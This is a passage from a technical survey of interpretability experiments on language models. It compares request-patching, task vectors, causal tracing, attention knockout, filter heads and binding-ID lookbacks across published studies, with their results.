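The tests covered 18 tasks, including translation, plurals, capital cities and operations on letters, on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. At the best layer, the swap preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models achieved with the examples in the prompt. Without either the examples or the swap, accuracy was 10% to 20%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) later used this comparison as a definition, counting a task vector as formed if inserting it works nearly as well as giving the examples and better than giving none.

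The main experiment is easier than request-patching because its target prompt has no examples, and so no competing instruction. Hendel and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the target prompt kept its examples of one task and the swapped-in state came from a different task. The table shows accuracy on the first task in a normal run, and on the second task after the swap.

| Task in the target's examples | Task in the swapped state | First task, normal run | Second task, after the swap |
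|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | Form ending in *-ing* | 0.96 | 0.95 |

As with *Paris*, the model's output follows the swapped state even though the prompt demonstrates something else. Accuracy is noticeably lower in two of the three cases, and Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that the examples left in the prompt may have interfered.

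They also compared the vectors directly, producing 50 for each task from LLaMA 7B with different examples and different unrelated words. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each task. Asked about a similar analysis of request states, Variengien said he hadn't done one, but he would expect a single cluster in the early layers, then clusters by request, and finally clusters by answer.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) says that how a model builds a task vector is poorly understood, and conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples.

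### An example on which the two accounts disagree

A request differs from a task vector, and Variengien's post gives an induction example for which the two predict different outputs. The source prompt ends in "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:" and the target prompt ends in "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:". Both begin with more examples of the same kind of task. The normal continuations are *K* for the source and *E* for the target.

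On a simple task-vector account, the state at the last colon holds the instruction to repeat whatever followed the same letter before. This instruction is identical in both prompts, so the swap should leave the output as *E*. On the request-patching account, the state holds the more specific instruction to find what followed *B*. In the target prompt, that is *3*, and the model does output *3*. Variengien presents this as an illustration, without a success rate.

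The result shows that a state can carry more than the general task, which is compatible with Hendel and colleagues' findings. Their experiment seems to have avoided this, because a state from "Plum →" that made the model look up the colour of a plum would not have given the right answer for corn. Perhaps the arrow's state holds the task before it holds the particular word. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer at which their procedure worked best, which would have favoured a depth where the model could still take the word from the target prompt. A swap after the last layer would necessarily have produced the plum's colour. In the induction example, the letter before the colon may reach the final position at a much earlier layer. Testing this explanation would require running both kinds of prompt through the same model and comparing the outputs layer by layer.

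### Swapping between an exam question and a sentiment task

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) swapped the last token's state between prompts for two different tasks. The source prompt asked the model to classify a text as positive or negative, and the target prompt asked a multiple-choice exam question with options A to D. Each task came with four solved examples. They tested GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B.

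The models still answered with one of the four letters after swaps at early layers, but answered *positive* or *negative* after swaps at later layers. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models first gather the permitted answers and then choose between them.

The experiment confirms that the last-token state can switch a model from one task to another at some depth, but it cannot show whether a request moved separately from an answer. Gupta and colleagues recorded only which set of options the output belonged to. If a late swap yields *positive*, the model may have copied its answer for the source text, R1(C1), or applied the sentiment task to the exam question, R1(C2). An exam question has no clear sentiment, so R1(C2) has no correct answer that a more detailed count could have used. In ORION's terms, the pair is not decomposable. A state that specified only the permitted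 words, and not how to choose between them, would produce the same result.

The count has a similar weakness at the early layers. It includes any letter from A to D, correct or not, so it would not reveal a swap that left the answer format intact but damaged the model's reasoning about the question.

Gupta and colleagues also tried to predict the switch with a probe that translates each layer's state into a ranking of possible next tokens. They looked for the first layer at which all the permitted answers occupied the top ranks. That layer matched the switch in three models but not in Llama3-8B, where *neutral* ranked among the top answers to the sentiment task even though it was not an option. The swap does not rely on the probe, and in Llama3-8B it still produced the change from letters to sentiment words.

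The newest model in these last-token experiments is Llama3-8B, from 2024. Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models from 2019 to 2023 and added none for their 2025 conference version, so the figures of 98 and 56 out of 106 come from models several generations old.

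## What it means to say that a step happens at a layer

The swaps in Pythia-2.8b could be summarized as showing that the model processes the question by layer 16 and searches the story afterwards, but "by layer 16" can mean three things. The request may be present in the last-token state after layer 16. It may first arrive there at layer 16, so that earlier states lack it. Or layer 16 may compute the request by turning the words of the question into an instruction to find a city.

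A successful swap establishes presence, since Bob's prompt doesn't ask for the city.

Identifying the layer where the request arrives requires comparing neighbouring layers. The change from *Bob* to *Paris* between layers 14 and 15 suggests that layer 15 brings the request to the final position. However, the state at layer 14 might already contain the request in a form that layer 15 overrides when it attends to the target's question.

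A last-token swap cannot show where the model computes the request. Layer 15 might build the request from the words of the question, or, as Variengien and Winsor suspect, it might mostly copy what earlier layers built at the question's tokens. The swap would give the same result in either case.

In their abstract, however, they write that the middle layers at the last position "process the request", which sounds like a claim about computation. Alexandre Variengien is more careful in his forum post, warning against treating L1, L2 and L3 as places where the model performs a specific computation. His most precise description is that L2 is an interface, with understanding of the request before it and retrieval after it.

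### The argument for late retrieval

The swap reveals more about what happens after this interface than about what happens before it. With Alice's prompt as the source and Bob's as the target, the argument that the model retrieves the answer after L2 has five steps:

1. After the swap at L2, the model outputs *Paris*.
2. The swapped state cannot contain *Paris* as a finished answer, because it comes from a run in which the model never saw Bob's story.
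3. No earlier position in the target run can have looked up *Paris* in reply to a question about the city, because the target prompt never asks that question.
4. The question about the city and the story about Bob therefore first meet at the final position, above L2, and the model picks out *Paris* there.
5. The model does the same on ordinary prompts.

Step 1 is a measurement, and step 2 holds unless the two stories have the same answer. Step 3 is the strongest because it follows from the architecture alone, which prevents the swapped state from affecting earlier positions.

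Two objections remain. The first is that, although *Paris* is selected late, the model has done most of the computation by then. The second is that step 5 does not follow from the steps before it.

### Stories that the model has already labelled

Step 3 rules out a lookup made in response to the source's question, but it doesn't rule out work that the model does on every story regardless of the question. As it reads about Bob, the model may record that Paris is the city and Bob the character. The late layers would then only have to select the entry with the right label.

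Some evidence supports such labels. Variengien's post discusses a study by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt in which the context places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Adding a particular vector to the model's internal states made it answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. Variengien concludes that the model links people to places while it processes the context, whereas request-patching concerns how the model determines what to retrieve.

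Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose a formula for states of this kind. Each item, or filler, is a vector f, each role is a vector r, and the state is approximately a sum of their products. For Bob's story this would be:

h = f(Paris) ⊗ r(city) + f(Bob) ⊗ r(character)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. If the role vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector u(city) whose dot product is 1 with r(city) and 0 with every other role vector. Multiplying h by u(city) leaves f(Paris). On this account, a request only has to supply the right u, and retrieval takes a single multiplication.

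Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula, followed by a linear transformation, to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." They took the state at the full stop, before any question had appeared. The fit explained over 60% of the variance in three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) and over 90% in models built to represent whole texts as vectors. But all the sentences had the same structure, and the fit alone doesn't show that a language model answers questions by this multiplication.

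The objection changes what "retrieval" covers but does not overturn the argument. In ORION's terms, the model may fill in the table while it reads, and the late layers run the query on it. The choice of *Paris* over *Bob* still depends on the request and has to happen above L2.

### An ordinary run may find the answer sooner

When the question follows the story, the question's tokens can attend to the story. In an ordinary run on Alice's prompt, the token *city* could already fetch *London*, and the last position could copy it from there. In the altered run, copying from there would give the wrong answer because the target's question has fetched *Bob*, so the model would have to search the story instead. Request-patching would then show that the late layers can search the story, but not that they normally do.

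The swap does rule out one version of this. If the finished answer normally dominated the last-token state by L2, the swap there would have produced *London*. But the answer could still be stored at the question's tokens at that point and copied to the last token by a later layer.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports something similar for factual recall, where a prompt names a subject and then a relation, as in "Beats Music is owned by". When the researchers stopped all relation tokens except the last from attending to the subject, the correct answer ranked lower among the tokens that certain attention heads promoted when they attended to the relation. Some of the answer had evidently reached the earlier relation tokens in the ordinary run. In ORION's terms, retrieval had begun at the request tokens before it began at the last position.

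Variengien and Winsor reply mainly by comparing against a natural prompt that combines Alice's question with Bob's story. This comparison is discussed in the section on whether a swapped model still works normally. Other experiments test the ordinary run more directly, by locating information at every position or by cutting the routes it travels.

### Swaps at every position and layer

An experimenter can repeat the swap at each position and layer and arrange the results in a grid. To track the request, the experimenter should use two prompts that share a story and differ only in the question. If the two steps are separate, swaps at the question's tokens should work in the early layers and lose their effect as swaps at the last position begin to work, somewhere around L1 to L2. The rhyme swaps in Gemma-3-27B showed a similar shift from one position to another.

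The prompts used to follow the answer should ask the same question and differ only in the city. Swapping activations at the city's name should now make the model answer with the source's city until shortly before L3, when swaps at the last position start to have that effect instead. Swaps at the question's tokens should never have it. If they do at some layers, those tokens hold the answer and the lookup began there.

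Causal tracing, a well-known version of the grid, uses noise instead of a second prompt. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with "The Space Needle is in the city of". GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, gives *Seattle* a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original state at one position, usually over several neighbouring layers, and calculates:

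tracing effect = p(Seattle | noise, restored state) − p(Seattle | noise)

*Relation Also Knows* (2024) adds noise to the relation, which corresponds to the request, instead of the subject. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, restoring the activations at the last relation token had by far the largest effect, and earlier relation tokens contributed little. This is consistent with the request ending up in a single state. But in a prompt like the one about the Space Needle, the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, so the effect does not show that the request was complete before it reached the final position. The noise may also disrupt the model, as Zhang and Nanda's comparison suggested.

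Swapping the residual stream at every layer and token position shows only where information is present and, through comparisons between swaps, where it arrives. To get closer to where it is computed, experimenters have to intervene on what a single attention or MLP module adds. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) does this and finds that the modules that contribute most to factual recall depend on the architecture. In Qwen-based models, early attention at the subject's last token contributes more than the MLPs there, which earlier work had emphasized. Conclusions about where recall happens in GPT-2 or GPT-J may therefore be wrong for newer models.

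### Attention knockout

Attention knockout prevents a position from attending to certain others at chosen layers. The experimenter sets those match scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so the corresponding attention weights become zero. The experimenter keeps the prompt the same and copies no state from another run. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as testing where critical information "propagates rather than where it is located".

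When a story is followed by a question, if the last position first processes the question and then retrieves the answer from the story, blocking its attention to the question should hurt performance only up to about L2, and blocking its attention to the story should hurt only after that. If the question's tokens had already found the answer, the last position would not need the story, but it would still need the question's tokens in the later layers.

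Geva and colleagues tested this on facts that models had learned in training, using 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J answered correctly. They blocked the last position's attention over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and over five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

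They call the earlier stage relation propagation and the later one attribute extraction. Variengien and Winsor consider this consistent with request-patching, since the relation belongs to the request and the subject to the context. It also partly answers the objection about ordinary runs, because both models still needed to read the subject late when nothing was swapped, so processing at the relation's tokens had not already completed the task.

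Geva and colleagues also translated each attention layer's output at the last position into a ranking of tokens. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model's eventual answer came first in at least one layer's ranking. When they blocked attention to the subject, this share fell to 30.2%. In the cases where the answer came first in an attention layer's ranking, its average rank in the subject's own state was 999.5, so attention wasn't simply copying an answer that was already prominent there. So even if the subject's state holds the answer among many other facts, selecting it is a substantial part of the computation. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings only approximate what a state contains, especially in early layers.

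They also fed states from early layers into later attention. Using early states for the subject reduced the share of successful extractions by up to half, while using them for the other words reduced it much less. A phrase like "is owned by" apparently needs little processing before it is usable, though a question about a story could need more.

A weakness of knockout is that information can bypass the block. If the experimenter blocks the direct route from the subject to the last position at some layers, the information may have already passed at an earlier layer or may travel through a third position. Blocking several layers at once reduces this problem but makes it harder to tell where one stage ends and the next begins.

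*Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeats the experiment in English and other languages and finds a less clear boundary. Geva and colleagues had counted every word outside the subject, except the last token, as part of the relation. The newer study marks the relation's tokens by hand and blocks six layers at a time. Blocking either the subject or the relation then causes large drops in layers 10 to 20. The relation may still arrive slightly earlier within that range, but this result does not support two stages with no overlap.

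### Hiding part of the prompt from a given layer onward

An experimenter can hide part of the prompt at every layer from a chosen one onward, rather than at only a few layers, and repeat the test with later and later starting layers. Performance recovers once the hiding starts after the model has taken what it needs from that part. If the model processes the request and retrieves from context in separate steps, then on ORION's stories it should be able to lose access to the question soon after L2 but need the story until about L3.

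*Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this method, which it credits to Suzanna Sia and colleagues, to tasks with two steps. In one task, the model sees five examples and has to give the opposite of a word and capitalize it, so that *fast* becomes *Slow*. The researchers hid the examples from the model at a given layer and all later ones. If the model learns both rules at once, its output should change directly from a useless answer to *Slow* as the starting layer rises. If it learns them one after the other, there should be a range of starting layers for which it answers *slow*.

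Yang and colleagues ran 15 such tasks on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts per task and five random seeds. They report the sequential pattern across the tasks, with the final answer increasingly replacing the intermediate one as the starting layer rose. They acknowledge that they chose clearly different steps, which makes such a pattern easier to see.

The experiment hides worked examples, so it separates two parts of an instruction rather than an instruction from a text. Another of their tests uses prompts closer to a stated request. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 69 prompts that each contained a task and a list of constraints, and hid only the constraints. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, scored how well the answers met the constraints. For constraints on the output format, the score rose sharply as the starting layer moved from 17 to 20. For tone and required content,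 it rose gradually, so there was no clear layer by which the model had taken in those parts of the request.

Hiding text in this way also blocks every position from attending to it, not just the last one. The method can therefore show how long the model needs the examples, but not which position attends to them.

Yang and colleagues therefore added a swap, which they call cross-task patching:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts for the two-step task, and average the last-token states at each layer.
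2. Insert the average into prompts for only one of the steps, without any examples.
3. Measure the accuracy on that step at the best layer, on a scale where 0 is the accuracy without examples and 1 is the accuracy with them.

The average for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.66, but the scores for the six tasks behind it vary widely:

| Two-step task | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then capital letter | 0.92 | 0.24 |
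| Capital city, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Opposite, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Last item of a list, then capital city | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Adjective from a list, then opposite | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Last item of a list, then first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

The score of 0.91 for opposites in the Spanish task is good evidence for separate steps. A state that held the whole instruction would have produced a Spanish word, which counts as wrong when the task is only to find the English opposite. At some layer, the state must therefore hold the rule about opposites without the rule about Spanish. The low score for Spanish alone makes sense if the second rule is added to the same state as the first, because the model would then translate the opposite instead of the given word.

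The high scores in the lower half of the table are less informative. When a prompt contains only one country, the complete instruction (take the last item and name its capital) gives the same answer as the second step alone. The first steps of these tasks, where the complete instruction and the single step give different answers, score only 0.29 to 0.44. Yang and colleagues suggest that the type of task or an entanglement of the two steps might explain the uneven scores.

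They also looked for the intermediate answer in ordinary runs by translating each layer's states into rankings of tokens. It was most prominent in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it in later ones. This result concerns when the model carries out the steps, rather than when it learns the rules. It shows only that the intermediate answer is present, and the model might not use it.

### When the question comes before the text

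Step 3 of the argument still holds if the prompt begins with the question, because the model has read the target's story after seeing the target's question, not the source's. But the objection about ordinary runs becomes more serious, because the model could mark the answer as soon as it reads it. The section on attention heads describes heads that seem to do this.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) found that language models answered multiple-choice questions about a text less accurately when the question and answer options came before the text. The study gave 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters four reading tests in both orders. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the text first and 54.5% with the text last, hardly better than with no text at all.

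Ok and Lee attribute this to the rule that a position can attend only to earlier ones. If the options come before the text, their states cannot reflect whether the text supports them. The last position can still attend to both, but it has to make the whole comparison itself. The gap was much smaller in models without this restriction. It was 2.3 points for models that process the prompt in both directions before generating an answer, and about zero for BERT and its relatives, which work in both directions throughout.

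Unfamiliarity with the format and forgotten options explained little. Five worked examples raised accuracy with the text last by only 3.1 points, and the models could repeat the options at least as well in this order as in the other. Direct interventions support Ok and Lee's explanation:

- With the text first, they blocked the options from attending to it. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%.
- With the text last, they replaced the options' states in the middle and late layers with those from the other order. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points.
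- They repeated the options after the text, without touching the model's internal states. Accuracy rose by 8.2 points.

The block reduced accuracy well below the 54.5% that the models reached when the text came last, so it may have disrupted the models as well as hidden the text. The other two interventions avoid that problem, and each recovers about half the gap or slightly less.

In these tests, much of the comparison between text and answer therefore takes place before the last position, which limits the claim that models retrieve at the end of the prompt. It does not show that questions should generally follow the text, because the harm comes from the model processing the options without access to the text. ORION's story prompts list no options, and request-patching also works when some of them begin with the question.

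### Locating a fact and changing it

If a model stores a fact at a certain layer, that layer should be the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used causal tracing to measure how strongly each layer was involved in recalling each fact. Then they altered the weights of one MLP layer with an editing method called ROME so that the model would give a false answer, such as Sweden for the location of a university in Madrid.

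The tracing results barely helped predict where an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing results added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing results and editing success was strongest when the edit had to make the model give the true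 answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same situation as causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing finds where a run carries the information, which need not be where an intervention can best change the output. They therefore do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. They also credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, which is where ROME makes its edits. Geva and colleagues cite the mismatch between tracing and editing as their reason for studying how models retrieve facts instead of where they store them.

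The same distinction applies to L2, where Variengien and Winsor's defence against misleading text can work even if the model composes its requests elsewhere.

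## Which attention heads carry the request and which find the answer

A last-token swap at L2 replaces the sum of everything earlier layers have written at the final position. If the answer changes from *Bob* to *Paris*, that sum must have carried the request, but the result doesn't show which attention heads or MLPs put it there. The swap also changes the input to every later component at that position, so it can't show which of them finds *Paris* in the story. To identify these components, researchers swap something smaller, such as the output of a single head or one of the three vectors a head uses when it attends.

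### What a single component adds to the answer

A head or an MLP can affect the answer directly, because its output stays in the residual stream until the model converts the stream into logits. It can also affect the answer indirectly, because later heads and MLPs take that output as input, which may change what they output. Simply swapping a head's output changes both the direct and indirect effects.

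Path patching, a method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, changes one route and leaves the others alone. Variengien and Winsor used it on Pythia-2.8b to measure direct effects in the basic version of the story task, to which they added questions about the season and the time of day. The procedure amounts to this:

1. Run the model on a prompt x, such as Bob's story with a question about the city, and store the output of every component at the final position.
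2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt, which here is just another prompt from the task with a different question, and store the output of one component, c.
3. Take the final sum from the first run and replace c's term with the one from the second run.
4. Convert the new sum into logits and check how far the correct answer's lead has shrunk.

The later components keep the outputs they had on x, whereas in an ordinary swap they would have reacted to the change. The lead is the average difference between the logit of the answer t and the logits of the answers to other questions about the same story:

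lead(x, t) = average over R′ ≠ R of [logit(t) − logit(R′(C))]

direct effect(c, x, t) = lead(x, t) − average over corrupted prompts of lead(x, t | c → logits taken from the corrupted prompt)

A component's direct effect is how much the answer's lead falls when we replace only that component's direct contribution with the one from a prompt that asks a different question. The total effect is how much the lead falls when we take all the logits from that other prompt. We divide the direct effect by the total effect to make different prompts comparable. Suppose *Paris* leads the story's other details by 8, and replacing one head's direct contribution lowers the lead to 7.4. The head's direct effect is 0.6. If replacing all the logits lowers the lead to −2, the total effect is 10 and the head accounts for 6% of it.

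A component can score well on this measure without retrieving anything from the story. If it raised the logits of all cities whenever the question asked for a city, it would lift *Paris* above *Bob*, and this contribution would disappear under a different question. Variengien and Winsor write that their definition does not count such components, but the formula seems to.

The largest direct effects in Pythia-2.8b come from MLPs in the late layers. An MLP works on one position at a time, so it can't retrieve information from elsewhere in the story. It can only strengthen what attention has already brought to the final position, or favour one kind of answer over another. To find the heads that retrieve the answer, the researchers therefore also checked which words each head attended to.

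### Different components for different stories

For each prompt, Variengien and Winsor listed the components that accounted for more than 3% of the total effect. On average, the lists for different prompts shared only 18% of their components. Lists can also differ because each direct effect depends on which corrupted prompts are used to measure it. To see how much this mattered, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and drew new corrupted ones. The lists then overlapped by 73% with three corrupted prompts per measurement and by 83% with twenty, so the choice of corrupted prompts explains little of the variation.

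Comparing only prompts that ask the same question raises the overlap, though not always by much:

| Question | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| All questions together | 18% |
| City | 23% |
| Character's job | 28% |
| Character's name | 33% |
| Season | 43% |
| Time of day | 56% |

In this version of the task, the last words of the prompt depend on the question, which may explain some of the difference between questions. But it can't explain why two prompts that both ask for the city have so little in common.

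Part of the reason is that some heads act mainly for one city. Head 9 in layer 22 attends to the city's name and raises its logit when the city is Cusco, but contributes little for any other city. Head 3 in layer 20 does the same for Valencia. These heads work more like separate rules for individual values than like a lookup function in a computer program, which would use the same code to return whatever value is stored under *city*.

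The word "modular" can mean that two steps happen one after the other, or that one reusable part carries out each step. The whole-state swaps support the first meaning, but the case study is evidence against the second, at least for the components that write the answer. Variengien and Winsor conclude that the modular division exists at the scale of layers but not of individual components. Swapping the whole state could not have revealed this, because it supplies the request to every later head at once, regardless of which heads the model uses for a particular story.

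The 18% figure may still exaggerate the variation, because a component that accounts for 3.1% of the effect on one prompt and 2.9% on another counts as a difference. The measure also covers only the last step. The same heads could match the question to the story every time and pass their result to different components, which write it to the logits. Testing that requires intervening on the matching itself.

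### Swapping what a head looks for, what it can match and what it brings back

In symbols, a head's attention works as follows, where i and j stand for positions in the prompt:

weight(i) = exp(q · k(i) / √d) / sum over all j of exp(q · k(j) / √d)

output = sum over i of weight(i) × v(i)

Here q is the query, k a key, v a value, and d the number of entries in the query and key vectors. Because the three vectors enter at different points, an experimenter can swap them separately:

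- **Query:** with the query from Alice's prompt, a head that reads Bob's story would match its words against a question about the city.
- **Key:** with different keys at the story's words, the same query would match other words.
- **Value:** with different values, the head would attend to the same words but bring back different information.

A last-token swap at L2 changes the queries of all later heads at the final position, because those heads compute them from the swapped state, but it leaves the keys and values at the story's words unchanged. If the later heads find the answer by matching queries to keys, swapping only the right queries should be enough to make the model answer the source's question.

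### Filter heads

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each prompt lists items and then asks for the one in a given category. Suppose the source prompt asks for a fruit, and the target prompt lists *Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone* and asks for a vehicle. The model normally answers the target prompt with *Scooter*. If the query carries the source prompt's criterion, which the researchers call a predicate, replacing the target's query with the source's should make the model answer *Peach*.

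Swapping one head's query at the last token redirected that head's attention from the vehicle to the fruit, but often had too little effect on the output. The researchers suspected that other heads were compensating, so they used 1,024 examples to search for a small set of heads whose queries, when swapped together, made the model favour the correct item. They selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, mostly in the middle layers.

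Swapping the queries of these "filter heads" made the item that fitted the source's question more probable than any other item in the target's list in 86.3% of 512 test examples. Swapping the queries of 79 random heads never did. This criterion is easier to meet than ORION's because it compares only the items in the list, not every token the model could output.

A query from a run with *Plum* as the answer might lead to *Peach* because the two words are related, not because the query contains the category. To rule this out, the researchers used source lists with no item that fitted the question, and the success rate was still 80%. They also averaged each source query over versions of the prompt with the answer at different places in the list, which removed information about order and slightly improved the result.

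The same heads worked for some other kinds of question:

| What the question asks for | Success rate |
|---|---|
| An object of a given category | 86.3% |
| A person with a given profession | 83.6% |
| A landmark in a given country | 57.6% |
| A person of a given nationality | 50.4% |
| A word that rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

The filter heads evidently match by meaning, and the model must find rhymes in some other way. The model also depends on filter heads more for some tasks than for others. When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented these heads from reading anything but the first token of the prompt, accuracy at picking an item fell from 100% to 22.5%. Blocking random heads in the same way left it at 99.6%. When they blocked the filter heads for counting the items in a category, accuracy on that task fell only to 89.8%.

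To test the keys as well, the researchers inserted the query for *fruit* and then swapped the keys of two items in the target's list, one that fitted the source's question and one that fitted neither question. In the example, *Peach* and *Watch* would trade keys. The model should then choose *Watch*, because the head matches the query to the fruit key now at *Watch* and retrieves the value of *Watch*. The model chose the predicted item in 432 of 552 cases (78.3%), which is good evidence that the key identifies an item's category and the value supplies the item itself.

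The two studies measured different things, which may explain why filter heads serve many different questions while the components found in Pythia-2.8b vary. Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for one set of heads that would work across 1,024 examples and counted both direct and indirect effects. Variengien and Winsor made a new list of components for every prompt and counted only direct effects. A model could use a stable group of heads to match the request and a changing group of components to turn the match into a word, but this remains a guess because the two studies have no model in common.

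### When the question comes before the list

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct picks the right item 99.32% of the time whether the question comes before or after the list. But when the question comes first, swapping the filter heads' queries almost never changes the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that in this case the model checks each item as it reads the list and marks those that fit, so at the end it only has to find the mark. The model can't do this when the question comes last, because items can't attend to a question that comes after them.

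They tested the idea by erasing the supposed marks, replacing the states at each item's tokens with states for the same word from a text with no question. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first, but only to 96.1% when it came last.

In a more demanding test, the researchers moved the mark to an item that neither prompt asked for. The source and target shared one list, and the researchers swapped the states at the final two positions as before. They also took the states of one item, say *Watch*, from a prompt whose question it answered, and the states of every other item from prompts whose questions those items did not answer. With the question first, the model consistently chose *Watch* over the answer to either the source's or the target's question when the swap at the end of the prompt was in the early or middle layers. With the question last, the mark had little influence.

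The filter heads stay partly active when the question comes first. When the researchers inserted queries from question-first prompts into prompts with the question last, the queries redirected the answer in 39.8% of cases. The model apparently prepares both methods and relies mainly on the marks when they are available.

These results are hard to reconcile with ORION's story task, where request-patching seems to work even with the question first. Sen Sharma and colleagues also swapped the whole states of the last two tokens, one layer at a time, so the difference isn't simply that one study swapped queries and the other whole states. With the question last, about 70% of these swaps succeeded between layers 30 and 55. With the question first, the item that fitted the source's question became more probable in the same layers but never overtook the target's own answer.

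The models may differ, or the kind of text may matter. A model can determine whether a list item is a fruit as soon as it processes the item, while a story may reveal only gradually which name belongs to the main character. Running the list prompts on one of ORION's models would help separate these explanations.

### Binding IDs and lookbacks

A model can pick a fruit from a list by category alone, but to answer what Carla is drinking when Bob is drinking something too, it also has to match each drink to a person. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, whose Alice and Bangkok experiment came up earlier, proposed that language models do this with binding IDs. The model gives a person and that person's attribute the same internal tag, and later uses the tag to get from one to the other.

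Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a fuller mechanism of this kind. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers propose that the model numbers the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. To retrieve something, it performs a "lookback", which has three parts:

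- The **address** is a copy of a tag, stored at the word that the model may need later.
- The **payload** is the information stored next to the address.
- The **pointer** is a second copy of the same tag, which the model brings to the position where it needs the information.

The pointer helps form a query and the address helps form a key, so the two match and attention retrieves the payload. Answering a question takes two lookbacks. The first uses the tags of the character and the object to retrieve the drink's order tag. The second uses that order tag to retrieve the drink itself.

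To test the second lookback, Prakash and colleagues used a target story in which, for example, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second. The question asks about Carla, so the answer is *coffee*. The source story reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, so the answer was *tea*, the first drink. They swapped the last-token state in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 80 prompt pairs that the model could solve. After layer 56, the swap produced *tea* every time. Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered *beer*, which is not the answer to either prompt.

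If the state had encoded a question about Carla, the model would still have answered *coffee*. *Beer* makes sense only if the state already encoded something like "the first drink" instead. In ORION's terms, the model had applied the request to the context but had found only the answer's position, not yet the answer itself.

Swaps at other positions suggest the following sequence:

| Layers | Position | What the state carries |
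|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names of the characters and objects | Their order tags |
| 33–38 | Each drink | The tags of its character and object, and its own order tag |
| 34–52 | Last token | The order tag of the correct drink |
| After 56 | Last token | The correct drink |

The second row comes from a swap in which the researchers reversed the story's two sentences without changing any names or drinks. They then replaced the state at *coffee* in one version with the state at *coffee* from the other, where the word had a different place in the story, and did the same for *beer*. The model switched to the other drink, although neither word had changed.

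Lookbacks also explain why a swap can fail even when it changes relevant information. Swapping the tags at the characters' and objects' names had the predicted effect only when Prakash and colleagues held the states at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched. In stories that stated whether one character could see the other, the swap had to cover more positions. Between layers 24 and 31, swapping only the states at that statement had no effect, nor did swapping only those at the question and answer, but swapping both sets changed the model's answer. An experimenter who tried one position at a time would have wrongly concluded that neither mattered in those layers.

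The test used only two characters and two objects, and an order tag that can only mean *first* or *second* might not extend to longer stories. How general such tags are may also depend on a model's training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on sequences in which tokens had to play one of two roles. When any token could play either role, swapping the internal representation of the role changed the answer as predicted in 98% of cases. When each token always had the same role in training, the swap almost never had the predicted effect, though the models still solved familiar sequences almost perfectly.

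In a second task, which required binding entities to attributes, Li and Webb again found that data diversity determined whether binding IDs emerged. The heads for Cusco and Valencia look like token-specific solutions, though Li and Webb did not examine Pythia.

### Five possible answers about one image

The belief experiments distinguish a place in the story from a finished answer, but no single swap tests for every kind of information. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts designed to do this. It studies Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Each image is a strip of panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. The model has to answer questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

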